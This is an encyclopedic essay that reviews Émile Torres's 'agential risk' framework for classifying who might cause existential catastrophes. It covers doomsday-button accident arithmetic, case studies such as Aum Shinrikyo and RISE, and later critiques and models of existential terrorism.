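# Agential risk: analysing existential risk by the agents who might cause it

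## Why Torres argued for studying agents as well as weapons

Agential risk is the part of existential risk that depends on who might cause a catastrophe, whether on purpose or by accident. An existential risk is a possible event that would end humanity or permanently and severely reduce its prospects. People who study such events usually sort them by what does the damage, such as an asteroid, a nuclear arsenal or an engineered pandemic. In 2016 the philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, proposed also sorting them by who might cause them.

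In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) objected that writers who described dangerous technologies in detail mentioned "psychopaths", "terrorists" and "malevolent governments" only in passing, without explaining how these differ from one another. Torres thought this was as unhelpful as warning that some future technology might kill everyone without naming the technology. An earlier post, *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (Torres, 2016), made the same criticism of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose influential 2002 paper on existential risk includes several taxonomies of risks but none of agents. Torres acknowledged that many people had written about one agent, superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability at almost all cognitive tasks, though most of them treated it as a technology.

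Torres published the idea in stages between 2016 and 2018. The post appeared in February 2016 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, and the longer paper, with the definitions, followed in August in a journal that the institute publishes. In December, Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, presented the argument to the wider readership of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and added some calculations about accidents. A book followed in 2017 and two academic papers in 2018. According to *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of the 2018 papers sets out the framework and the other gives real people as examples. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, dates the approach to 2018, which matches those fuller papers, but its core had already been published in 2016.

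The 2017 book *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* introduces existential risk to students and new scholars, and a good part of it concerns agents. In *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, a very favourable review in the journal *Futures*, Umbrello (2018) called the material on agents "a welcome and novel inclusion". Umbrello's only real complaint was about loose use of the word "posthuman". Umbrello listed an affiliation with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which had ties to Torres, so the praise was not fully independent. The review also restates Torres's central argument without testing it.

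### The definitions

Torres divided Bostrom's definition of existential risk into extinction risks, in which everyone dies, and stagnation risks, in which humanity survives in a permanently deprived state. People in that state would have something like the life chances of present-day North Koreans or of people in the Paleolithic.

Stagnation is less clearly defined than extinction, and the idea reflects the period in which Torres was writing. Beard and Torres, in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe the first wave of research on existential risk as explicitly transhumanist, meaning that it hoped people would enhance themselves far beyond present human limits. In 2016 Torres still shared that outlook, and held that anyone aiming at stagnation would have an ideology incompatible with such a future. This greatly lengthens the list of suspects, because many movements would like to settle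 society permanently in a form that a transhumanist would call stagnant, while very few people want everybody dead.

Torres defined a tool as any technology that an agent could use to achieve its ends. The tools that matter most here are dual-use technologies, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A uranium enrichment plant, for example, can supply power stations or bombs. An agent is any entity, whatever it is made of, that can choose its own actions. This includes states, cults, lone individuals and any machines that can choose. Harm then requires an agent-tool coupling, the pairing of an agent with a sufficiently destructive tool. Torres pointed out, for example, that engineered pandemics require engineers.

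Put that way, the claim is close to true by definition, since a tool is something that an agent uses. Torres also qualified it. The February post allowed for one or two exceptions, and the passage on coupling that Umbrello quotes from the book includes the phrase "under normal circumstances". Some catastrophes involve no coupling. Commenting on the forum LessWrong as philosophytorres, Torres agreed that risks from nature are non-agential, as are those from failures of coordination, such as climate change and biodiversity loss. The August paper classes climate change and biodiversity loss as "context risks", which raise or lower the danger from nearly everything else. Torres still needed an argument that people would learn much by studying the agents, because the definitions only establish which risks involve them.

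### Two worlds

The argument is a thought experiment, and all three pieces from 2016 contain a version of it. In Torres's *Bulletin* piece, world A has many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world, and almost every citizen can get them. World B has only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population can get it. Anyone who considers only the weapons will choose to live in B. But if the people in A are peaceniks and the people in B are psychopaths, A seems the safer choice.

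This shows that danger depends on agents as well as tools, and that an estimate of existential risk that ignores agents omits a factor that can matter more than the number of weapons. Torres's criticism of the literature is fair.

The thought experiment doesn't justify a new subfield, though. It is persuasive because its two populations differ far more than real ones do, and Torres conceded in the same article that human beings have changed little in 30,000 years while their technology has changed enormously, which is a decent reason to keep watching the technology. A government could also accept every step of the argument and still decide to restrict access to the weapons, or to build safeguards that work no matter who controls them. Neither policy needs a classification of would-be destroyers. To justify the classification, Torres also needs to claim that different types of agent call for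 different precautions. The thought experiment doesn't support that claim, because everyone in A is alike, and so is everyone in B.

World A has another problem, which is that peaceful people have accidents.

### Error, terror and the arithmetic of accidents

Torres uses "agential terror" for a catastrophe that an agent causes on purpose and "agential error" for one that an agent causes by accident. The February post credits the pairing to the British cosmologist Martin Rees, among others. Rees put both "terror" and "error" in the subtitle of his 2003 book *Our Final Hour*, which *End of the world?* reviewed in Issues in Science and Technology. Ten years later, in the film *Our final century?*, he warned that even a lone individual might come to do global damage by error or terror. Torres added the claim that the distinction is about an agent's intentions and so makes no sense until somebody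 has described the agent.

An agent's intentions may not match the outcome. Torres imagined a doomsday cult that accidentally releases something lethal while still preparing its attack, and a state that seeks regional power but misjudges how many nuclear missiles it can fire without the resulting smoke and cold killing everyone. Jones considers the terms "error" and "terror" too narrow and, in the 2023 chapter *Beyond 'Error and Terror'*, turns to global political, economic, social and legal systems.

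As examples of real accidents, Torres cited false alarms that nearly led to nuclear war and mistakes in well-regulated laboratories. One example, the suggestion that the 2009 swine flu began with a laboratory error, is doubtful. The physician Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, cites a better precedent, a pandemic of the late 1970s that came from an organism preserved in a laboratory.

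Torres suspected that error might be a greater danger than deliberate action, because far more agents could cause a catastrophe by accident than would ever want one. The *Bulletin* article illustrates this with a "doomsday button", Torres's device for asking who would end the world if anyone could do it with a single press. Suppose that Earth has 10 billion people, that only 500 of them have a button, and that each of the 500 has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. The chance that all 500 get through a decade without pressing it by accident is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 99.3% per decade.

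If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| People with a button | Individual chance per decade | Chance of catastrophe per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 99.3% |
| 69 | 1% | 50% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 92% |
| 500 | 0.002% | 1% |
| 10 billion | one in a trillion | 1% |

With 69 careless people, the chance of the world ending is about 50%. Holding the total risk to 1% per decade with 500 buttons would take an individual rate of about 0.002%, or one accident per 50,000 people per decade. The last row is roughly world A, where almost everybody has access. Torres wrote that if humanity could create a population like A's, the spread of dangerous technology "wouldn't matter much", but later conceded that good character might do nothing to prevent accidents. The concession is right, because even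 a population of peaceful people would not have an accident rate as low as one in a trillion.

This calculation assumes that the accidents are independent, so one person's accident doesn't affect the chance of anyone else's. If all 500 buttons shared one faulty component, so that either every button went off or none did, the chance of catastrophe would be 1% per decade instead of 99.3%. Real accidents fall somewhere between these cases, because people share equipment, training and bad habits, and they also learn from near misses. The 1% figure is also invented for illustration.

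Sotos built a general model along the same lines, using two quantities: *E*, the number of entities able to end civilisation, and *P*, the chance per year that a given entity will do so. The probability that civilisation survives for *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by *E* × *P*. With Torres's 500 people and about 0.1% a year, that is less than a year and a half. Sotos acknowledges assuming that the entities act independently, the first trigger ends civilisation, the technology never fails, and near misses change nobody's behaviour. *E* counts only those who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. For nuclear weapons, Sotos put *E* at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, far below Torres's 500.

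In this model *P* covers every reason for pressing the button, from hatred to ineptitude, so the arithmetic can't show that error is worse than terror. But Sotos notes that when individual rates vary around an average, civilisation does worse than if everyone had the average rate. Take 500 people with an average chance of one in 500. If they all share that rate, the chance of catastrophe is about 63%. If 499 of them would never press the button and one certainly will, the average is the same but catastrophe is certain. This supports Torres's claim that the statistical freaks are the people to study, because when one person carries nearly all the risk, finding that person removes nearly all of it.

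### What Torres wanted the analysis for

The most specific proposal in the *Bulletin* article was to match types of agent to types of technology, so that government agencies could focus their counter-terrorism on plausible pairings and ignore many others. A negative utilitarian, who believes that morality is only about minimising suffering, would want a method that kills everyone if bent on destruction, because leaving survivors in misery would defeat the purpose. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial civilisation but preserve the human species, so a follower of his would have reason to avoid such a method.

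The idea is neat but untested. Torres infers what people would choose from what they believe, but gives no case in which this predicted anyone's choice. The advice on timing is also untested, and the evidence for it is thin. Torres expected apocalyptic feeling in the Islamic world to rise around 2076, the year 1500 in the Islamic calendar, because the year 1400 fell in 1979, when the Iranian Revolution and the seizure of the Grand Mosque in Mecca took place.

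Torres also considered changing the agents themselves. Philosophers including Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had discussed "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs, genetic engineering or other interventions to increase empathy and a sense of fairness. This might reduce terror. To reduce error as well, Torres suggested adding cognitive enhancement, based on studies that link general intelligence with fewer accidents.

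This is hard to reconcile with the August paper, written four months earlier, in which Torres argued that higher intelligence is not strongly connected to avoiding errors. The evidence given there is that humans are the most intelligent animals, yet they caused climate change and multiplied the ways they could go extinct. Both positions may hold if intelligence makes a person less likely to err at a given task but also gives the species more dangerous tasks. Enhancement would then both reduce and increase risk, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The table also gives reason to doubt how much enhancement would help. Even a drug that halved everyone's accident rate, which would be a remarkable success, would lower the risk only from 99.3% to 92%, whereas taking the button away from 499 of the 500 people would lower it to 1%.

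There is also an argument against publishing this kind of work. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) uses the term for risks that arise when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. An analysis of who might destroy the world, and with what, is an obvious candidate. It could point a dangerous person towards a suitable method, or inspire one by treating earlier killers as major figures in world history. Torres discussed this problem in one of the 2018 papers, *Agential risks and information hazards*, in *Futures*.

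The objection applies more to some parts of the project than to others. People who want humanity gone already know their own motives, and a list of those who have said so in public reveals little, though it may flatter them. Matching motives to weapons is riskier, but Torres thought this part would be the most useful to governments. An analysis that helped police predict which weapons a group was likely to seek could also help the group choose them.

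## The people and groups Torres thought might want to destroy the world

In the August 2016 paper, Torres asked who would press the doomsday button deliberately rather than by accident, and concluded that fewer kinds of agent would do so than one might suspect.

Anyone who presses the button to cause extinction, Torres argued, must meet two conditions. The agent must not value surviving the catastrophe, and must want everyone else to die. A person who meets both is omnicidal, meaning that he or she wants every human being to die. (The August paper uses "omnicidal" for the second condition alone and calls the combination "true omnicide".)

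Most of the agents usually considered dangerous would not want to destroy the world. States want territory and power, which are worth little without people to rule. The Irish Republican Army wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland, which it could not have done by annihilating humanity. Even suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots die so that their own group will survive. In the February post, Torres called this concern for the group's survival "post-conflict group preservation" and found it in al-Qaeda, North Korea and Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right mass murderer.

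Stagnation requires neither condition. Someone who wants to cripple civilisation permanently may hope to survive the collapse, and may not want to hurt anybody.

The two conditions describe a state of mind fairly clearly, but they are a poor guide to who might actually end the species. For example, RISE, a group that two college students started in Chicago in the early 1970s, planned to kill most of humanity to save nature. Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, who study terrorism, write in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* that a small cadre of environmentally conscious revolutionaries would then repopulate the Earth. According to the journalist Brendan Koerner, one founder had in mind eight male-female pairs. The founders later narrowed their target to five states around Chicago, and fled to Cuba when the plot failed.

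RISE meets neither of Torres's conditions, because its members meant to survive. But with only sixteen people left, humanity could easily die out. Torres would call this accidental extinction agential error, even though the group would have killed everyone else deliberately.

One of Torres's own cases raises the opposite problem, because the conditions cover only extinction by killing. In September 2010 James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington, demanding programmes about reversing civilisation and an end to human births. Police shot him dead. Torres thought Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. A person could press that button without wanting to die or to kill anyone, and humanity would still be extinct in about a century.

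### The four human types

Besides superintelligence, the August paper lists four types of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose.

Torres called the first type "idiosyncratic actors", people with private motives. The main example is Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, who murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999 and then killed themselves. They were ready both to kill and to die, so Torres argued that they would have pressed a doomsday button if they had had one and their hatred had extended from their schoolmates to the whole world. Harris, at least, had written in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind, which is better evidence than the school bullying Torres mostly relied on. Torres worried about this type in particular because it probably has the most potential members.

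The other example is Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a long zoning dispute. In 2004 he drove an armoured bulldozer through several buildings in his town, then shot himself. Nobody else died. In February Torres had used Heemeyer to illustrate "a death wish for humanity". By August Torres was using him as the model of someone who might wreck civilisation without meaning to kill anyone. Torres concedes in a footnote that luck may have helped prevent deaths, since Heemeyer fired at propane tanks. The case is weak evidence for either attitude to human life because Torres used it to illustrate both, though they are opposites.

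Torres offered an argument that an ecoterrorist might find convincing. If the American cockroach had halved the world's wild vertebrate populations in forty years and started a mass extinction, people would exterminate it. Humanity has done both, so a radical who gives all species equal worth might conclude that humanity should be exterminated too. Torres acknowledged that nearly all environmentalists are peaceful, and that even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement rejects force. Torres used Lee as the example of someone who might cause extinction, and Kaczynski, who wanted people to outlive industrial civilisation, as the example of someone who might cause stagnation.

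In Torres's account, religious terrorists differ from political ones because some care more about the next world than this one. Apocalyptic groups worried Torres most. They believe they are fighting the last battle in history, so they have no supporters to keep happy or future negotiations to protect. Torres divided them into movements that have advocated "something along the lines of omnicide", such as Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State, and movements that have practised mass suicide, such as Heaven's Gate, 39 of whose members killed themselves in California in 1997.

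Torres then admits that no notable group has combined the two, but thought that the ingredients for such an ideology already existed and that one might yet emerge. However, apocalyptic belief has a long history, and Torres had written a book on it. If a search of that history turns up no major sect that wanted everyone dead, including its own members, the combination is either very rare or very hard to sustain in a group. A sect has to promise its recruits something, and most promise that the faithful will survive.

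States, the last human type, can cause extinction only by mistake, but they could cause stagnation by gaining control of the world. Torres imagined North Korea ruling the world, or a demagogue capturing a benevolent world government. Torres also listed some agents that had failed the extinction test, including al-Qaeda, because it wants Islamic law everywhere, and American "dominionists", Christians who want government to follow biblical law and whom nobody classes as terrorists. However, stagnation has to be permanent, and the paper gives little reason to think that any of these regimes would last for ever. Without such a reason, the category includes almost any movement with a harsh programme and global ambitions.

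### Where Islamic State belongs

Torres changed position on Islamic State during 2016. The February post lists the group among the agents that want their own side to survive and, a few paragraphs later, among those that might want to end civilisation. The August paper uses it as a leading example of near-omnicidal religion. By December, Torres was listing it beside the IRA as a group that would defeat its own purpose by using weapons of total destruction, because Islamic State wanted Muslim control of the Middle East.

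The December view is better, since a group can believe that the world is about to end and still have detailed plans for governing it. The August paper contains the evidence for that view. In the prophecy it describes, Muslim forces defeat "Rome" at the Syrian town of Dabiq, and a third of the victorious army goes on to conquer Constantinople before Jesus descends on Damascus. The prophecy is extremely violent, but nearly every stage requires a living Muslim army, and at the end God, not Islamic State, judges those who reject Islam.

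### From motives to goals

The December article also introduced negative utilitarians, who fit the two conditions more closely than any of the earlier types. An empty world contains no suffering, and a person who destroys the world for that reason has no reason to spare himself. Torres took the point from a 1958 paper by the philosopher R. N. Smart, who described a "benevolent world-exploder" and asked whether such a person would not be the saviour of mankind.

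Smart used the world-exploder as an objection to negative utilitarianism, to show that the theory has an absurd consequence. The philosopher Simon Knutsson calls it the most discussed argument against the theory, and traces it to 1955, when Ingemar Hedenius made a similar argument in Swedish against his own moral view. Torres's new agent therefore began as a hypothetical figure that critics invented to argue against a theory. People who hold the theory don't necessarily want to do what its critics say it implies, and Torres named no negative utilitarian who had tried. In their Irregular Warfare Initiative article, Kallenborn and Ackerman include the wish to end suffering among the motives terrorists could have for destroying humanity, but say that such motives are by no means common.

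The closest real case came in May 2025, when a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. The ideology behind the attack was efilism, an extreme form of antinatalism (the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence). Efilists think life contains so much suffering that it would be better for it to end. The bombing supports Torres by showing that a philosophical objection to life itself can lead somebody to violence, which was only a conjecture in 2016. The target also fits the bomber's belief, as Torres's method would predict, because a fertility clinic exists to create new people. But he attacked one building with a conventional bomb, and people who hate all existence may still choose targets near home.

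Torres's most systematic attempt to find real cases was a 2018 survey, *Who would destroy the world? Omnicidal agents and related phenomena*, which collects individuals who have wished for the death of humanity or the destruction of civilisation. It improved on Torres's 2016 work by relying more on what people had written and said. The survey includes the Gaia Liberation Front, whose declared mission is human extinction. It also includes James Ellison, who led an American far-right militia, the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, and believed that Christ would return only after a race war between white Europeans and everyone else. Ellison is an odd choice for a survey of omnicidal agents, since one side is meant to survive a race war. The survey is also qualitative, so it shows that such people exist but doesn't estimate how many there are or what share of them ever act.

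Cases like Ellison's may explain the next revision. In the 2023 chapter, Torres stopped sorting agents only by identity and motive and added a second classification by goal. There are four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Torres treats goals as largely independent of motives, so two ecological radicals may want quite different things. Applied to the cases above, the scheme gives roughly this result:

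| Agent | Motive | Closest goal | Intended survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Ecological | Killing most people | About sixteen members |
| Kaczynski | Ecological | Destroying civilisation | Humanity, without industry |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Religious | Apocalyptic war | Members and people "with great karma" |
| Islamic State | Religious | Apocalyptic war | The victorious Muslims |
| Ellison | Religious | Apocalyptic war | The winners of a race war |
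| Lee | Ecological | Extinction, by ending births | Nobody, eventually |
| Harris | Personal hatred | Extinction | Nobody |
| A negative utilitarian | Ethical | Extinction | Nobody |

This is much clearer than the 2016 list. It separates RISE from Lee, whom the 2016 list would group together as ecoterrorists, and it can classify Islamic State without settling whether "omnicide" is the right word. It also shows how few agents want extinction. All the organised groups in the table expected somebody to survive, and the agents who did not are a hostage-taker, a schoolboy and a hypothetical agent proposed by a philosopher. The Gaia Liberation Front would be an exception, but it is known for its declarations, not for any attack.

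### What Aum Shinrikyo's members expected

Writers on existential risk often cite Aum as the group that actually wanted to end the world. Its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least twelve people and injuring thousands. Torres interpreted the attack as an attempt to start the apocalypse.

In *Terror in the Mind of God*, the sociologist Juergensmeyer (2000) reported interviews he held in Tokyo less than a year after the attack. He met two Aum officials, some volunteers at the group's last bookshop, and a former member whom the book calls Takeshi Nakamura. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, had predicted a third world war in which evil forces would use nuclear weapons and poison gas. He taught that people "with great karma" and those under Aum's protection would survive and build a new world. Nakamura had longed to be one of these survivors, and when he heard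 about the gas, he assumed that Armageddon had begun. He and his colleagues suggested that Japanese officials had staged the attack on themselves to distract the public from America's secret capture of their government.

The interviews are good evidence of what ordinary members believed, but weaker evidence of why Asahara ordered the attack. Nakamura had joined only two months before the attack, and the leaders had not told him about the plot. The officials who spoke to Juergensmeyer were trying to save their organisation, and one of them said he didn't know whether Asahara was guilty. Nakamura, who by then was convinced of Asahara's guilt, suggested three motives: Asahara wanted to be like a king, he felt trapped by police investigations and wanted to go out "with a bang", and he wanted to look like a saviour whose prophecies came true. The second motive is very close to the one Torres attributed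 to the Columbine killers. If Nakamura was right, the leader of the best-known apocalyptic terrorist group may have acted partly as an idiosyncratic actor.

Other accounts make Aum's aims sound more destructive. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in an interview with the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, said Aum wanted to cleanse the world by destroying it. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara was teaching by April 1990 that purifying the world required mass destruction. But in both accounts, some people survive. Lifton said the destruction was to make way for a pure, new people, and in the timeline salvation becomes selective, so some are saved. Torres even quoted the doctrine about great karma in the August paper, just after introducing Aum as an example of a near-omnicidal movement.

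The sources disagree about how much of the destruction Aum meant to cause itself, but they agree that it expected survivors. That makes it similar to RISE. Aum was dangerous, and the catastrophe it wanted or welcomed could have gone further than it intended, but it is not an example of a group that wanted humanity to end.

### Belief as evidence of intent

Justin Meggitt, a Cambridge scholar of religion, objected more generally in *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"* (2020) that researchers use the word "apocalyptic" in at least three senses. Some mean only that an attack is catastrophic, some also mean a desire for a new world, and some mean a connection with ancient religious texts. Researchers then use evidence about one sense as evidence about another.

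Meggitt also doubted that apocalyptic belief controls people's behaviour as much as terrorism researchers assume. People may hold such beliefs superficially, or only now and then. Jehovah's Witnesses have kept theirs at the centre of their religion for generations without becoming violent. Apocalyptic groups are often most violent when belief is fading and members are starting to leave, the opposite of what one would expect if belief drove the violence. Frances Flannery's 2016 book on apocalyptic terrorism, a main source for Torres's August paper, emphasises a verse from the Book of Revelation in Breivik's manifesto. Meggitt found that Breivik quotes Revelation only this once in 1,518 pages, as often as he quotes Tennyson.

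Meggitt proposed that people stop calling any terrorism apocalyptic. In the abstract of a longer article from the same year, *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, he concedes that this is unlikely and asks for a narrower definition and more caution. The historian Christopher Andrew replied to the shorter piece that Islamic State's leader had told his followers that the final battles were upon them, and that some Islamist extremists regard acquiring weapons of mass destruction as a religious duty. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks researchers invented these beliefs, but it shows only that such groups might kill as many people as they could, not that they want to kill everyone.

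Torres's own figures support Meggitt's argument. The August paper cites a 2010 poll in which 41% of Americans thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, and a 2012 poll in which 83% of Afghans expected the Mahdi, an Islamic messianic figure, in their lifetime. Torres presented these believers as a group from which extremists might come. But 41% of American adults is roughly 100 million people, and almost none of them has tried to hasten Jesus's return, so the belief is of little use for identifying violent people.

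Torres anticipated the complaint that all this rests on anecdotes, and replied in a footnote to the August paper that if one person or group might someday be able to destroy the world, the statistical oddities are exactly the cases to study. This is right as far as it goes, because studying typical terrorists tells us little about an event that only a very unusual person would cause, and a single confirmed case is enough to refute the claim that nobody could want to destroy the world.

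Most of Torres's cases are not confirmed examples of people who wanted to destroy the world. Harris and Klebold attacked a school, Heemeyer a town and Lee an office building. Torres is guessing that they would have destroyed the whole world if they could. Studying only people who attacked somebody can't show whether hatred of humanity predicts violence. A researcher would also need to know how many people write about such hatred in a diary and never act on it.

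### The forecasts

Torres expected the danger to grow. *Apocalypse Soon*, a 2016 article for *Skeptic*, argued that apocalyptic terrorism might be one of the greatest threats to civilisation by the end of the century. The August paper gives three reasons and extends the forecast to ecoterrorists and idiosyncratic actors.

The main reason is environmental. Climate change and the loss of species would cause hunger, migration and conflict, which would push some people towards religious explanations and some environmentalists towards violence. As an example, Torres cites a 2015 study that linked climate change to drought in Syria and then to the civil war, and adds that the war helped Islamic State become powerful. This last step is incomplete, because the group's predecessor was already fighting in Iraq before the drought began.

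The second reason is population growth, since a larger population will contain more extremists if they remain a fixed share of it. Torres called this a growth spurt, but the paper's projection of 9.3 billion people in 2050 is only about a quarter more than in 2016. Torres admitted that the number of people trying to stop extremists would grow as well.

The third reason is that new technology would upset society so quickly that some people would conclude the world was ending. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, gives this idea some support. It argues that AI is creating conditions that have historically come before political violence, partly by disrupting labour markets. The argument is theoretical and draws on research into anti-technology extremism. The people it describes would resemble Kaczynski more than Aum, since they would want to stop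 the machines rather than kill everyone.

Besides 2076, Torres advised scholars to watch 2039, the 1,200th anniversary of the disappearance of the Twelfth Imam, whom many Shia Muslims expect to return as the Mahdi. Torres also advised them to be especially careful every April, because the American far right attaches meaning to 19 April, the date of the deadly end of the Waco siege in 1993 and of the Oklahoma City bombing two years later. Anniversaries may well help police decide when to guard a federal building, but they are much less useful for anticipating the destruction of the world, which has never happened.

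All of this is hard to check, even ten years later. Torres gave no numbers for the growth, and ordinary terrorism statistics count attacks and deaths, while the forecast is about the beliefs behind them. Whether apocalyptic terrorism has increased since 2016 depends heavily on whether Islamic State counts as apocalyptic, and Torres gave different answers to that question within a single year.

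## Whether individuals and small groups could do it

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, accept much of what Torres says about motive. They cite Torres's book and think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would like to exterminate the species. But they find that such people's ambitions have always far exceeded their abilities, and they judge that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the near to medium term. Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, an interview for the University at Albany, quotes Ackerman as saying that the risk is "not something that I would lose sleep over at the moment".

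Kallenborn and Ackerman use "existential terrorism" to mean action by a non-state group or individual that might, intentionally or not, destroy humanity or civilisation. They exclude most of what Torres called stagnation, because scholars disagree about whether a permanent global dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe. They discuss that case separately and say that including it would add many more possible perpetrators, as it did for Torres.

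### The three pathways

In an existential attack, terrorists try to cause the catastrophe themselves. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that engineered disease is the only existing weapon that a small group could plausibly make and use on that scale, because organisms reproduce and spread. Even so, natural barriers and medical responses make it very hard for any disease to kill everyone, and experts disagree about how far biotechnology will change that. Terrorists could not plausibly collect enough nuclear weapons to threaten the species, so they would have to provoke states into using theirs, perhaps by staging an attack and framing a rival government. Such an indirect attack works only if the governments react as the terrorists hope.

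An existential spoiler is an attack on a measure that protects humanity from another danger. If a large asteroid were approaching and a saboteur ruined the mission to deflect it, everyone might die even though the saboteur had not directly harmed anybody. Some saboteurs might not want a catastrophe. Radical environmentalists, for example, could sabotage a project to cool the climate because they thought the project would damage nature.

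Terrorism with ordinary aims can cause systemic harm as a side effect. After a biological attack, governments might restrict research so severely that scientists could not stop a later natural pandemic. A large attack could also divert a government's money and attention from worse dangers, or provoke a reckless response.

Kallenborn and Ackerman rate each pathway by how much the terrorists must want existential harm, how capable they must be, and how far success depends on circumstances. Their discussion comes to roughly this:

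| Pathway | Desire for existential harm | Capability needed | Dependence on circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Strong | Extraordinary | Lowest of the four |
| Indirect attack | Strong | High | High, since rival nuclear states must already be close to war |
| Spoiler | Usually strong | Often modest | Very high, since another disaster must be imminent |
| Systemic harm | None | Can be low | Very high, since many other things must then go wrong |

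A demanding attack is unlikely because few groups could carry it out, and an easy attack that depends on circumstances is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe because the circumstances are rarely right. If terrorists disrupt a climate summit, governments can hold another one a few weeks later. Astronomers found an asteroid in 2022 that is big enough to destroy humanity, but they don't expect it to cross Earth's orbit for centuries, so sabotaging a deflection mission today might have no effect. Terrorists can make up for a lack of skill with luck, or the reverse, but a catastrophe needs both a capable group and the right moment, so it is unlikely if either is rare.

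This is a good argument, though motive and circumstances may not be independent. An asteroid on course for Earth would be widely reported, and would give apocalyptic groups a date and a target. More people might therefore want to attempt sabotage just when it could end the world. Kallenborn and Ackerman partly allow for this by advising governments to watch for spoilers whenever such a danger appears.

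Very contingent events also sometimes happen. One of their examples of systemic harm, a crude assassination that starts a war between great powers, is more or less what happened in Sarajevo in 1914. They call their ratings preliminary and put no number on "extremely low", so a reader could take it to mean one in a thousand per century or one in a billion.

### Whether motive is worth studying

Rees argued in *Our Final Hour* that if millions of people could each destroy the world, a single irrational act or mistake would be enough to destroy it. On this view somebody would do it, so there is little point in asking who it would be.

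In *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, Turchin (2016) reached a similar conclusion while trying to extend Torres's list. Turchin added superpowers, corporations, blackmailers with doomsday weapons, and people who work on preventing existential risk, since they might inspire a terrorist. The map uses colours to separate agents that already have the technology to destroy humanity, such as superpowers, from agents that want to but can't, such as Islamic State and the peaceful Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. Turchin expected technology to pass from superpowers to smaller and smaller agents until millions of people had biotechnology laboratories at home. Turchin wrote that by then only the number of agents with risky technology would matter, whatever their exact motives.

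Bostrom made the argument more systematically in 2019 with his vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. One such capability would be a weapon that is both hugely destructive and easy to use. Bostrom assumes that any large population contains an "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so severely harmed them. The argument holds even if nobody can identify these people.

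Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in 100 million would use such a weapon. If all 8 billion people could get one, there would be about 80 willing users, and a programme that dissuaded nine-tenths of them would still leave eight, so motive would hardly matter. But if only a million people had access, the chance that any of them was willing would be about 1%, and making willingness ten times rarer would reduce the risk as much as cutting the number of people with access to 100,000. Turchin and Bostrom are right about a world in which almost everyone has the weapon. Until access is that widespread, motive and access matter equally, and it makes sense to work on whichever is easier to change.

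Kallenborn and Ackerman also reply that, although a lone person might someday be able to cause an existential catastrophe, a group could do so much more easily at present. Members of a group usually need to share a goal, and people don't join a plan to kill everybody for friendship, romance or thrills, as they might join other violent movements. They need a shared ideology, and few ideologies recommend killing everybody. So although individuals with the motive almost certainly exist, groups with the motive are rare.

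The reply is persuasive as long as members have to know what they are working on. But a few people with an extreme aim can use the labour of many who don't share it, as when Aum Shinrikyo's leaders hid the subway plot from ordinary members. The reply would also be weaker if a machine could do the colleagues' work.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More* (*Health Security*), Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether biological risk comes mainly from the many people with few resources or the few actors with many. In their model, an actor who intends an attack has to complete *N* steps. The chance of completing each step follows an S-shaped curve as the actor's power increases. It is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. Power follows a power-law distribution, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. The steps are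 independent, so an actor with a chance *s* of completing each step has a chance *s*^*N* of completing them all.

Imagine a million weak actors with a 10% chance at each step, and 100 strong actors with a 90% chance. If every one of them tried once, the expected number of successes would be:

| Steps | From a million weak actors | From 100 strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
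| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 35 |

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the paper's main result. When the chain of steps is long, weak actors' chances of completing it fall so quickly that having more of them can't make up for it, so a successful attack would probably come from a powerful actor. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors soon become the more likely source. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on success. If each weak actor had a one-in-a-million chance of completing one step, a million of them would produce at most one expected success, however easy the other steps became.

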